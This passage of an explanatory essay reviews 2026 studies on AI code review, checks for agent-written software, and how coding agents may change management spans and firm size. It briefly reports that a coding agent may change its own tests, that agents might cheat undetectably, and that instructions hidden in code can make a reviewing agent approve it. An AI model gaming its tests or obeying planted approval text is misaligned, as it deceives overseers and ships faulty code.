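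Monperrus presents no new data, but the team that compared human and AI comments has also studied what happens when projects adopt AI reviewers. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects from May 2022 to February 2026. Each project began with human review, then added language models that commented on changes, and later added agents that could also look up context and run tools. The researchers measured the days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines of code. They also counted six warning signs, or "review smells", such as a decision that takes more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines, or one reviewer who handles at least half of an author's pull requests.

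The table compares the period with agent reviewers with the period before any AI reviewer.

| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Pull requests with an agent reviewer | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | Change in days | Change in share with a warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 36% | 8.5 | −2.5 | +2.0 points (not significant) |
| Heavily from the start | 93% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) | +4.4 points |
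| Rapidly, once agents arrived | 76% | 10.4 | −4.5 | +2.5 points (not significant) |

Decisions became faster in two of the three groups, and the warning signs did not become rarer in any of them. The researchers did not count bugs, so "quality" here means the quality of the process. The increase in warning signs in the group that adopted AI heavily comes mainly from the sign about repeated reviewers, which a project sets off almost by definition if it uses the same AI reviewer on nearly every change. This is a reason to worry about narrow feedback, but it does not show that the code got worse.

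The gain in speed may partly reflect the size of the changes, because waiting time was measured per thousand lines. A two-day wait for a 500-line change counts as four days per thousand lines, and the same wait for 1,000 lines counts as two. In the two groups that became faster, agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. The share of changes above 500 lines stayed flat overall, though, so size probably does not explain the whole gain. The projects also chose their own reviewers, and other things about the projects may have changed at the same time.

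In the study, when an agent opened the review or several agents took part, an agent usually inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote that they could not reproduce the bug but that the change looked very reasonable, and the project merged it. Human review of this kind is close to the formality that Monperrus describes.

### Checks that can replace reading

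Programmers have stopped reading part of their programs before. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) compares coding agents with FORTRAN, which began translating programmers' instructions into machine code in the 1950s. Checking every machine instruction became impractical, and engineers came to rely on test suites and proofs that the translation was correct. Ferris and Bonilla note that the comparison is limited because a coding agent has to guess what an incomplete request means and may change its own tests.

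A company can start checking before any code exists by having the agent write a plan for a person to approve. For the order cap, the plan might say that the system will count each customer's orders per clock minute. A product manager could notice that this would let a customer send a full quota in the last second of one minute and another in the first second of the next. A plan takes a few minutes to read and is easy to correct. But approving the plan does not catch code that departs from it, or mistakes in details it leaves out. Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues tended to say that code authors now discuss design with them less in advance, partly because an agent can build a version so quickly.

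Automated tests come next, and they can check every change with little effort. They catch a change that breaks an old feature if somebody wrote a test for that feature, but they miss anything nobody thought to specify. If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in both. An agent that reads "per minute" as a clock minute will write a test for the clock minute, and the faulty cap will pass. Ferris and Bonilla cite research showing that models write much less accurate tests when the code they are given is wrong.

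A second model can read every change, including those that no person has time for, and can catch slips, contradictions and known security weaknesses. The faults it misses depend on how much it has in common with the model that wrote the code. Suppose a company uses two reviewing models, each of which misses 20 of every 100 faults. If their misses are independent, only four faults get past both. But if 15 of the 20 are of a kind that both models miss, about 15 get past both, and the second review catches only about five more faults instead of 16.

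Starting the reviewing agent without the conversation of the agent that wrote the code keeps it from adopting that agent's reasoning, and a model from another provider may miss different errors. Monperrus recommends requiring several agents, based on different models, to agree before a change is accepted. These measures help little if every model checks the code against a ticket that is itself wrong. Monperrus also warns that an attacker can hide instructions in the code that cause a reviewing agent to approve it, and nobody has a complete defence against this yet.

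A company can then save its reviewers' time for changes that could do serious harm, such as those that affect payments or passwords or that risk deleting data. Suppose 18 of the team's 90 daily changes are risky and each needs 40 minutes. Reading them all takes 720 of the 960 minutes, which leaves time for eight of the other 72. This is a much better use of the time than reading whichever 32 changes come first.

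But this depends on sorting the changes correctly. If the company recognises only 15 of the 18 risky changes, its reviewers have time to read 12 of the remaining 75. If they choose these at random, each risky change the company missed has only a 16% chance of being read by a person, and about a dozen risky changes a week would go unread. Risky changes are easy to miss because changing one line in a shared settings file can affect every customer.

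Agarwal and colleagues analysed writing by practitioners, who expect such a policy to shorten waiting times and a rule that people must review everything to lengthen them. Organisations have chosen very different rules. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", as quoted by Newman and colleagues, while guidelines from Debian, which develops a free operating system, require human review of every pull request.

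The last check is a staged release, in which the company gives the new version to a small group of customers, watches for problems and gradually extends it to the rest. If something goes wrong, the company rolls back to the previous version. A staged release can reveal problems that no reviewer or test anticipated, such as a cap that blocks a legitimate customer, but it is poor at finding rare faults. If the shop handles 50,000 orders a day and 1% of them go through the new version, a fault that affects one order in 10,000 will appear about once every 20 days. Rolling back also does not recover orders that the system has already lost.

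### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied one person who relied on most of these checks together, interviewing her twice and examining six months of project records. She ran a platform that a healthcare practice used for notes, scheduling and payroll. She had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built the platform herself.

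She described each feature and approved or corrected the agent's plan. The agent wrote the code and ran the tests, and a separate agent reviewed the change without seeing the earlier conversation. She then tried the new version on a private copy of the system before deciding whether to release it. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several providers, and no model saw the others' answers. She also decided which lessons the agents would keep for later sessions. The system was designed to keep the agents away from the practice's live data. She therefore exercised most of her control at the points where an agent's work would become permanent or start to affect the practice.

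Ferris and Bonilla compared the existing checks with 84 items from four outside security references and found that the checks covered 69 of them (82%). This does not show that the platform was secure, because a check can exist and still not work. The references are also public, so the models that helped build the checks may have learned from them.

Several of the checks themselves failed. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that they had produced a usable backup. An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so if 10 out of 100 checks never ran and the other 90 passed, it would show a pass rate of 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor incorrectly flagged a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly started an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform.

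The operator had learned not to trust a test just because it passed, so she had faults deliberately put back into the system to see whether the tests would catch them. This is a good habit for anyone who relies on agent-written tests, and it does not require the ability to read code. Making a backup unusable and waiting for an alarm would also have revealed that the backup monitors were faulty.

The operator's private copy worked well for pages and features she could try herself. The clearest failures were in things she could not see, such as backups and audits, where she depended on what other software reported. The agents that reviewed changes came from the same model family as the agent that wrote them, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors. This is a single case with no comparison group, and the operator had helped design the process she was describing, so it cannot show whether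 the checks reduced the number of defects.

### Defects and incidents

There is little independent evidence on defects. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents said they saw subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but would have changed how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after accepting the fix. But respondents saw the same kinds of mistake recur across pull requests less often than before, and reported no clear change in how often authors failed to show they had tested their code.

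These are developers' impressions, and only about 9% of those invited gave usable answers. Someone who reviews twice as many pull requests will see twice as many faulty ones, even if the code is no worse. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, but the results do not make its AI coding tools look good.

At the company with the doubling target, the rates of reversed changes and follow-up fixes did not rise. But even at a constant fault rate, more changes mean more faults. If one pull request in 50 contains a fault, a company that goes from 1,000 to 3,000 pull requests a month has 60 faults a month instead of 20. None of these studies counted the faults that reached customers.

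Practitioners' articles, some of them from vendors, report better figures. Agarwal and colleagues quote a claim that the AI review tool CodeRabbit found about 82% of planted bugs, with a false-positive rate of 15%. They treat such claims as opinion and did not test them. Planted bugs may also be easier to find than those an agent introduces by accident.

### Code that its authors do not understand

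Every form of human checking requires somebody who understands the software well enough to judge it. Engineers used to gain much of this understanding by writing the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), which Ferris and Bonilla cite, reports an experiment in which agents improved the first version of a program but left users understanding it less. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

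The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code. In a final task, everyone had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The students who had used the agent did only slightly better, even though they started from better code. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, the students who had used the chatbot throughout did better.

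Reviewing the agent's work did not make up the difference. Students who accepted its edits one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. The groups had only seven and six members, and the first group knew more to begin with, yet it still scored below the chatbot group's average. Reading code closely may teach people less about it than writing it does, which would be a problem for a company that expects its engineers to stay competent by reviewing.

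The experiment lasted about two hours and involved students, a small game and a model that is now old. It doesn't show how well an engineer understands a system after working on it with agents for a year. People would need that understanding less often if agents were better, and one student asked what the point of learning it was when AI could build everything. But a company still needs it when an agent makes a mistake that the tests don't catch.

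Agarwal and colleagues describe how the loss could reinforce itself. Reviewers who skim learn less about the code, which makes their next reviews worse and gives junior colleagues less to learn from. This is a hypothesis drawn from practitioners' writing, and nobody has yet measured the whole loop. Some developers already act on the concern. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed had built an agent to help with reviews but was reluctant to let it run every day on its own, because reviewing code was the main way to find out what was happening in the product.

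## How many managers and layers a company needs

People who understand a company's software spend part of their day answering questions from colleagues who don't. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) bases an economic theory of the firm on such questions. In its model, production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers. This makes sense when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem. At the online shop, an engineer who meets a strange database error can take it to her manager without knowing which of 500 colleagues has seen it before. Passing problems up also keeps routine work away from the people who know most. Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, wrote in 1924 that he worked fairly hard, but only on exceptions (quoted in Ide and Talamàs, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence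 in the Knowledge Economy*).

### A manager's time as the limit

A manager can take on more subordinates until their questions fill the working day. This gives a formula for the span of control:

span = 1 / (time per question × problems per worker × share escalated)

Suppose a question takes a tenth of the manager's day, each worker meets one problem a day, and workers escalate half of their problems. Each worker then uses 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of the manager's day, so the manager can have up to 20 subordinates.

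Coding agents change two of these numbers. An engineer who directs agents gets through more work and so meets more problems, but the agents also solve many that she would have escalated. The table calculates the combined effect for an invented company with 8,000 workers. If every manager has the same span S, the number of levels above N workers is log(N)/log(S), rounded up, a formula used in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026). The top level is the chief executive, and the others are management layers.

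| | Problems per worker | Share escalated | Span | Management layers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1 | 50% | 20 | 2 | 420 |
| With agents that leave many questions open | 5 | 20% | 10 | 3 | 888 |
| With agents that leave few questions open | 5 | 2% | 100 | 1 | 80 |

If there are five times as many problems, each manager can still oversee 20 workers only if the workers escalate no more than 10% of them. If they escalate more, the company needs more managers, even though its workers and agents solve far more problems without help than the workers did before.

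The formula covers only the time managers spend answering questions. Managers also hire people, set pay, settle disputes and monitor subordinates who might otherwise work less hard, and a coding agent does little to reduce that work.

The same arithmetic applies to an engineer who supervises agents. If each agent needs an answer twice an hour and each answer takes her six minutes, she can keep five agents busy. She has become a management layer herself, because she now directs the agents that do the work. A company that removes a layer of managers while its engineers start directing agents may therefore have as many layers as before. Farach cautions that supervising an agent may not take up time in the same way as supervising a person, and that this needs a separate test.

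### When agents make mistakes

A company can reduce how often its workers escalate problems by hiring people who know more, but those people cost more. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025, revised March 2026), Xu, Hou and colleagues model this choice in a company with two layers. Workers escalate to experts, who can solve every problem and represent middle managers. The company then adds AI that makes mistakes. People have to check its output, and they need the relevant knowledge to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

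AI can automate work or augment people, at either the worker or the expert level. Xu and colleagues give coding agents such as Claude Code as an example of worker-level automation.

| Use of AI | What the AI does | Who checks it | Knowledge required of workers | When the span narrows first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker-level automation | Does the easier tasks | Workers | Rises | If workers used to escalate more than half of problems |
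| Worker-level augmentation | Helps workers with harder tasks | Experts | Falls | If workers used to escalate less than half |
| Expert-level automation | Answers workers' questions | Experts | Drops once, then stays the same | Always, on adoption |
| Expert-level augmentation | Helps experts answer faster | Experts | Falls | If workers used to escalate less than half |

Under worker-level automation, AI does a share r of the tasks. Let v be the time a worker needs to check one of them, h the AI's error rate and q the time needed to redo a faulty one. If a task done by hand takes one unit of time, the average task now takes

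(1 − r) + (v + h·q)·r

AI saves worker time if v + h·q is below 1. The next table shows the staff a company needs to handle 100 problems in a given period. It uses the wages and times behind one of Xu and colleagues' charts, with an assumed error rate of 10%. At that rate, each automated task still takes 0.48 units of a worker's time.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Workers | Share of problems a worker can solve | Experts | Span |
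|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 41% | 30 | 3.37 |
| 40% | 79 | 51% | 24 | 3.25 |
| 80% | 58 | 80% | 10 | 5.84 |

At first the span narrows slightly, because each remaining worker is responsible for more problems and the company has not yet raised its hiring standard enough to make up for it. Later it hires much more knowledgeable people. With fewer workers, paying each of them for extra knowledge costs less in total. Workers must also know at least as much as the AI to check it, which is why those in the last row can solve exactly 80% of problems. Escalations then fall faster than the number of workers, so the span widens. If AI becomes capable and reliable enough, the company hires only workers who can solve everything, and the expert layer disappears.

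In the model, more reliable AI surprisingly raises the standard for new workers. The company has fewer errors to correct, so it needs fewer people and can afford better ones.

The number of experts falls throughout the example partly because the model holds the amount of work fixed. If the company in the middle row used its savings to take on a quarter more work, it would need about 99 workers and 30 experts, almost exactly the staff it had before AI.

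In the other three cases, AI makes expert knowledge easier to get, so the company hires workers who know less. These workers need help with more problems, which can narrow the span until the AI saves more expert time than the extra problems take up. The effect is strongest when AI answers questions instead of the experts. With the values from another of Xu and colleagues' charts and the same 10% error rate, a company that adopts such a system goes from hiring workers who can solve 65% of problems to workers who can solve 31%, and the span drops from 3.6 to 2.1. Even if the AI could answer every question, the span would rise only to 3.8, because experts would still check the answers.

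Xu and colleagues say the span narrows at first under all four uses of AI. Their formulas support this for AI that answers workers' questions, but in the other cases it depends on how much workers escalated before. Suppose the company hires workers who know a tenth more. If the old ones could solve 20% of problems, the new ones can solve 22%, and escalations fall only from 80% to 78%. If the old ones could solve 80%, the new ones can solve 88%, and escalations fall from 20% to 12%. Extra knowledge therefore relieves the experts much more at a company that already escalated little, and automating workers' tasks there widens the span from the start. Augmentation narrows the span at such a company, because a small loss of knowledge sends many more problems to the experts.

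Xu and colleagues warn companies not to cut managers in expectation of later savings, since doing so may create a bottleneck just when the AI's work needs the most checking. This advice is sensible for a company that replaces its experts' answers with AI, but less pressing for one that automates coding, because the span of control in the worked example narrows by less than 4%.

All these results assume that people check everything the AI produces. But at the company with the doubling target, about a third of pull requests ended up with no human review. A company can widen its spans quickly by skipping checks, because people don't escalate faults they haven't noticed.

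### Decisions that stay with people

Farach, who works at Microsoft but writes in his own name, asks what happens if AI takes over most of a manager's routine coordination but some decisions still need a person. Let c be the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes up. Then

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK) and span = 1/c

Here c₀ is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI the company uses for coordination, γ is how effective that AI is, and f is the time per subordinate that AI cannot save. As the company adds AI, c falls towards f and the span rises towards 1/f.

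With Farach's illustrative values of 0.3 for c₀, 0.06 for f and 1 for γ, the span starts at 3.3, reaches 12 when K is 10, and never exceeds 16.7. If f were zero, the span would be about 37 when K is 10 and would keep growing. By the model's approximation, a company with 8,000 workers could go from about 3,400 managers to about 510, but no lower, however much AI it added.

The remaining time goes to decisions that can send the work in very different directions and whose alternatives are impractical to try first. Farach's example is an editor deciding whether to run a contested story. Many software decisions are easier to test. For example, agents can build several versions of the order cap, and the shop can try one on a few customers. Farach accepts that computing replaces judgement when alternatives are this easy to try. Promising a large customer a higher limit in a two-year contract is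 harder to try out, so f may be low for technical design and higher for commitments to outsiders.

The ceiling depends on the assumption that each additional subordinate brings more of these decisions. If a project requires ten difficult decisions however many people work on it, those decisions take up some of the manager's time but do not limit how many people the manager can supervise. Farach proposes testing the assumption by checking whether managers still spend as much time per subordinate on such decisions after AI has taken over the routine work.

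He assumes values for f rather than estimating them. The nearest evidence he cites is Pan and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of choices in software and research projects. AI models chose correctly 62.3% of the time on average when the evidence needed for a choice was already available, but only 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. However, training improved the models' performance, and the benchmark did not measure managers, so it cannot show how much of managers' time AI will never save.

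Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, predict flatter companies with wider spans. Their prediction depends on the assumption that, as the work gets harder, making AI more capable costs no more than hiring more skilled people. They do not claim that it always holds. Under this assumption, management becomes an attractive place to use AI because senior people are expensive. In Farach's model, by contrast, some decisions stay with a person however capable AI becomes, and in the model of Xu and colleagues, staff spend time checking AI's mistakes. These assumptions explain most of the difference between the papers' predictions.

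### AI that does the work and AI that only advises

Ide and Talamàs model a whole economy in which people differ in what they know and companies can run as many copies of an AI agent as they can pay for. Every copy knows the same amount. Autonomous AI can do the work itself or answer other workers' questions, while advisory AI can only answer questions.

Autonomous AI widens some managers' spans and narrows others'. In the example behind Ide and Talamàs's charts, each question takes half of an expert's time. Before AI, the most knowledgeable expert supervises 8.5 people, who can solve about 76% of problems. If agents arrive that can solve 42.5% of problems, the top experts switch to supervising them, and their span drops to 3.5 because these agents need help more often. The switch is still profitable because the agents are so cheap. The least knowledgeable existing experts end up with wider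 spans. If the agents can solve 85% of problems, the top experts can supervise about 13 of them, and everyone who is still an expert has a wider span than before.

The two kinds of AI also benefit different people. Weak autonomous agents harm the least knowledgeable workers, who have to compete with them and also lose access to the best experts. Advisory AI helps these workers most, because it answers their questions without competing for their jobs. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a rule that restricted AI to giving advice would protect these workers but reduce output.

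Ide and Talamàs's prediction for beginners partly matches that of Xu and colleagues, who also predict that automating workers' tasks reduces demand for people who know little. But in Ide and Talamàs's model, an agent can perfectly replace a person with the same knowledge, and nobody has to check its work, so companies have no reason to require beginners to know as much as the AI.

Both models rank knowledge on a single scale, so an expert knows everything that the agents below her know. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead lets people and machines be good at different things. A person can then be unusually likely to solve the problems that a machine fails to solve. In this model, escalation improves the match between problems and people but does not let anyone handle more problems. Coding agents seem to fit this model better. An agent may know more programming languages than any manager at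 the online shop but nothing about what the sales team promised a customer, so the right person to ask may work in another department and have no higher rank.

### Layers after companies adopted AI

The best-known statistical evidence on layers comes from *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025). Ewens and Giroud worked out the layers of American public companies from their employees' online résumés. One version of the paper covers over 2,500 companies and 16 million employees, and another covers over 3,100 companies and 7 million. In both versions, companies have ten layers on average and became flatter after adopting AI.

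Ten layers is a lot, because even with a span of three, a company with ten layers would have almost 20,000 people in the bottom one. Either real spans are much narrower than the 20 in the earlier illustration, or layers inferred from résumés reflect seniority as well as who reports to whom.

Ewens and Giroud's paper appeared in the year that coding agents began to spread, so nearly all of the AI adoption it covers must have been of other kinds. The same is true of a 2023 paper by Babina and colleagues, cited by Farach, which found that companies investing in AI became flatter, with a smaller share of middle-ranking and senior employees. At that time, "AI" in a company mostly meant software that predicts or classifies, for instance to forecast demand or detect fraud. Companies became flatter after adopting these kinds of AI, but the results cannot show what happens when agents write most of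 the code.

They also don't establish the cause. Ewens and Giroud find that companies facing greater threats in their product markets have flatter hierarchies, and such threats may also push companies to adopt AI. A company that shrinks also needs fewer layers, even if its spans stay the same. With a span of 20, a company with 8,000 workers needs two management layers, while a company with 400 needs one.

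Flattening may also have drawbacks. In the same data, companies with more layers performed better operationally and produced more patents, though they had higher administrative costs. Flatter companies coped better with the shock of Covid-19. Because the companies chose their own structures, a manager cannot infer from these comparisons what would happen if she removed a layer.

*Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* examined companies that adopted an older technology, software for organising shared work. Compared with companies that did not adopt it, they later hired fewer managers per non-manager and asked for fewer skills in adverts for managers. The researchers conclude that the software reduced the need for supervision and did not make managers better at supervising. In the span formula, this means that workers brought fewer questions,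 while managers took as long as before to answer each one. If coding agents work in the same way, the share of problems that workers escalate will affect the number of managers a company needs more than AI assistants for managers will.

More recent figures are weaker evidence. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which about 41% of employees said their company had cut management layers in the previous year. Employees can often see that a layer has gone, but they may not know whether AI was the reason, and companies also cut managers to save money.

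### Fewer jobs for beginners

Newer evidence on junior employees points in the opposite direction from Babina and colleagues' finding. Xu and colleagues summarise two large American studies from 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people early in their careers had fallen by about 13% since 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of senior people in those occupations was stable or rose. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mainly automates tasks, and were much smaller where it assists people. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell by roughly 9% to 10% within six quarters at companies that adopted generative AI, while senior employment hardly changed. Junior employment fell mostly because these companies hired fewer people, not because more left.

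With fewer juniors and the same number of seniors, companies have fewer workers per expert, which is the early narrowing that Xu and colleagues predict. They read the evidence as support for their model, and the difference between automation and assistance fits it well. But many other causes could produce the same ratio. For example, a company that expects a bad year usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, which affects beginners most. Senior engineers also aren't necessarily managers, so the number of juniors per senior can fall without any change in who reports to whom.

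Remote work is another possible explanation. Much of the work most exposed to AI happens on a computer, so people can also do it from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting next to someone experienced, and a company whose staff rarely meet may prefer to hire people who need less training. This would reduce junior hiring in exposed occupations even if AI had no effect.

If remote work caused the fall in junior employment, the fall should appear in all jobs that people can do from home, including those that AI does badly. If AI caused it, the fall should be largest where AI automates the work, including in jobs that require people to be in the office. The fall is concentrated in automated work, which supports AI as the cause unless automated jobs are also the most remote ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger's results also support the AI explanation, because they measured AI adoption company by company.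 But early adopters may have had more remote staff to begin with, and both causes could be at work in the same company.

What a company should do about it depends on the cause. If remote work is to blame, beginners could be worth hiring again once they spend more time with experienced colleagues. If automation is to blame, Xu and colleagues' model implies that companies will still want some beginners, but only those who already know enough to check an agent's work. People used to learn much of this in their first years on the job, by doing the easier tasks that agents now do. The models in this literature take the supply of experts as given, but a company that hires few beginners for ten years could run short of the experts who answer questions, whose time limits the span.

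## How large firms become

A company can avoid hiring more workers and managers by buying work from another company. The online shop, for example, can pay a provider to handle card payments instead of hiring its own payments team. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies don't buy all their work this way, and why, if organising work internally is better, one company doesn't do all of it.

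He answered that both methods have costs. Buying work means finding a supplier, agreeing on a contract and checking the result, while doing it internally means directing employees, which becomes harder as the company grows. A company therefore expands until organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying it from outside.

AI agents can lower the cost of coordinating work inside a company by carrying information between departments, but they can also lower the cost of buying from outside by finding suppliers and connecting their products. We therefore can't tell from Coase's argument alone whether AI will make companies larger or smaller. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that the result will depend on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. In fast-moving fields, a company's own AI tools soon fall behind the models available to outside specialists, so companies will buy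 more and shrink. Large companies have more to gain where knowledge lasts longer.

### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) focus on the costs inside the company. They wrote it at Google DeepMind, which develops AI, but it expresses their personal views. They stress that their results follow from their model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

They distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work productively with others. In their example, a company with m members, who can be people or copies of an AI agent, produces

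output per member = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(k − 1)

Here L is the company's competence and k is its members' average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of dealing with more colleagues, and it shrinks as the company grows if k is below 1. Output per member is highest at

best size = 1.75 / (1 − k) − 1

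| Coordination (k) | Best size | Output per member at that size, if L is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| Above 1 | No upper limit | Keeps rising with size |

Competence does not appear in the second formula. If every member becomes twice as competent, output per member doubles at every size, so a company that was best at six members is still best at six. But raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.99 makes the best size 29 times as large, while output per member only about doubles.

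The exact sizes mean little. Imas and colleagues admit that their formula is somewhat ad hoc, and if the 1.75 in it were 3, the best size at a coordination of 0.75 would be 11 instead of 6. Being the wrong size can also make little difference. At 0.75, a company of 12 produces only 4% less per member than a company of 6, so a real company could be twice its best size without anybody noticing.

### Why a team can beat a more capable AI

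Suppose the work needs both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Competence in the model is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2/(1/coding + 1/writing), which is low if either skill is low. Either specialist alone has a competence of 1.8. A company of three coders and three writers averages 5 on each skill, so it has a competence of 5 and produces 13.8 per person, compared with 5.0 per person for a company of six coders.

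An AI agent might score 4 on both skills and coordinate as well as these people do. It would be more than twice as competent as any of them alone, but a company of six copies would produce only 11.0 per copy. The copies all have the same weaknesses, so adding more of them doesn't help make up for those weaknesses. Imas and colleagues call the human team's advantage "mosaic intelligence".

This advantage does not fully protect people's wages, because a company can rent as many copies of an AI as it likes while the supply of skilled people is fixed. In the example, all fourteen people stay employed when AI matches the average person working alone, but the AI lowers the price of what they make, and specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90. The argument also depends on there being only one kind of AI. A company that combined models with different strengths could build a mosaic without people.

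The example also includes coordinators, who have a coordination score of 0.97 but are poor at both coding and writing, so a test of individual skill would rank them last. Adding one to a team of six specialists raises the best size to seven, and before AI arrives the coordinator earns nearly ten times what she could earn outside these companies. If AI then surpasses everyone at coding and writing but not at coordination, she earns more than the specialists, though all of them earn much less than before.

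### Smaller first, then perhaps much larger

Better AI can shrink a company indirectly, by giving it a reason to use more agents, which may coordinate less well than people. Suppose people have a coordination of 0.9 and agents 0.7. An all-human company then has a best size of 16.5 members. If agents become competent enough to make up half the members, average coordination falls to 0.8 and the best size falls to 7.75 members, fewer than four of whom are people.

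If agents later coordinate better than people, the effect reverses. A larger company gains more from good coordination, so it uses more agents, which raises its average coordination and lets it grow further. Once the agents' coordination passes 1, a single AI-only company can produce more cheaply than several smaller ones, and in a large enough market it comes to produce nearly all the output. As agents improve, it may need fewer of them, because demand for its product is limited.

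Along the way, people can lose their jobs gradually if they work in the same companies as agents, or suddenly if they work in separate ones, because the human companies can all fail at about the same time. In one example, the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero when AI coordination reaches roughly 0.85, well below the threshold for a giant company.

Today's agents appear to be far below that threshold of 1. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord that correspond to a coordination of 0.48 to 0.68. In that range, doubling the number of agents raises output by about 40% to 60%. The estimates probably understate what groups of agents are worth, because they leave out the value of finishing sooner. It is unclear whether agents will ever pass 1. Even if they do, Imas and colleagues expect that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply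 contracts would probably prevent a single company from taking over.

The model also counts agents as members of a company, while payroll figures count only employees. A company with 50 employees and 5,000 agents is therefore small by payroll but very large in the model. For this reason, Imas and colleagues want researchers to record what companies spend on agents as well as on staff.

### Other routes to concentration

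A year earlier, *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argued that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem to be built into people but not into AI. People can pass on only part of what they know, and most would rather work less, whereas agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design them not to shirk. Koh is an author of both papers, so their agreement on this is not independent support.

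Hadfield and Koh describe two further ways companies might grow. First, a company can use the data its agents produce as they work to improve them, then copy the improvement to all its other agents. The largest company would have the most data, so its costs might keep falling. Second, agents that learn skills in one industry may be useful in another, so one company could enter many markets. In a model that Koh developed with Chen and Elliott, the economy can switch suddenly from many specialised companies to a few very broad ones. Hadfield and Koh add that a large company may not have power over prices, and that such power may not harm customers.

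Hadfield and Koh are less certain about how agents will fit into a company. Other agents may be able to direct an agent more easily than people can, and agents may find ways to cheat that people can't detect. Hadfield and Koh also ask who should make the last decision when agents and people make different kinds of errors. They cite an economic model by Zhong (2025), in which each participant in a chain may fix an existing error or add a new one. The participant with the highest rate of fixing errors relative to its rate of adding them should go last. Suppose an agent fixes 60% of errors but spoils 10% of correct work, while a person fixes 30% and spoils 2%. The agent's ratio is 6 and the person's is 15, so the person should go last even though the agent fixes twice as many errors. The order would reverse if the agent improved enough to raise its ratio above 15.

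Copies of one agent are also likely to make the same mistakes, like the similar reviewing models described earlier, so one misread rule could spoil work across a whole company. *Organizing Intelligence* accounts for the fact that copies may coordinate well because they are similar, but cannot fill each other's gaps for the same reason. It does not include the risk of a company-wide failure, which could make a giant AI company less attractive than the formula implies.

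### Building or buying software

Companies face a small version of Coase's question whenever they need a new piece of software. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) gives a rule for legal work that can also be applied to software. If buying costs p per unit and producing costs c per unit plus a fixed amount F per year, with p above c, a company should produce the work itself once it needs at least

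q* = F / (p − c)

units a year. Suppose the online shop rents a tool for tracking complaints at $600 per user per year. Its own version would cost $100 per user to run, plus a fixed $50,000 a year. Of this, $15,000 is the cost of building it, spread over its lifetime, and $35,000 is upkeep.

| | Fixed cost per year | Price of the rented tool | Users needed to justify building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $50,000 | $600 | 100 |
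| Agents cut the building cost by 90% | $36,500 | $600 | 73 |
| They also cut upkeep by a third | $24,800 | $600 | 50 |
| The vendor then lowers its price | $24,800 | $350 | 99 |

Making the software almost free to build lowers the threshold only from 100 users to 73, because upkeep is the larger cost, as it often is. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, repeats a rule of thumb that operation, maintenance and later changes make up 60% to 80% of what software costs over its lifetime. The sources for this rule date from 1980 to 2002, and agents can now do some of the maintenance, so the share may be changing. Vendors can use agents too, and the last row of the table shows how one could win the customer back. Klotz thinks vendors are more likely to add features than to lower prices.

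Upkeep includes fixing security weaknesses. A vendor can fix a weakness once for all its customers, but the shop would have to find and fix its own. Klotz cites research from 2024 in which more than 62% of programs written by language models had weaknesses attackers could exploit. Those models are old, so the figure may not hold for current agents, but the shop would still have to check its software.

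If the shop builds its own tool and the tool loses customers' complaints, the shop bears the full consequences, because the providers of coding tools disclaim responsibility for whether the code is correct or lawful. Buying a tool instead does not entirely remove this problem. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) explains that one company may carry out a task while another has to defend the result, and the evidence needed to defend it may belong to the supplier.

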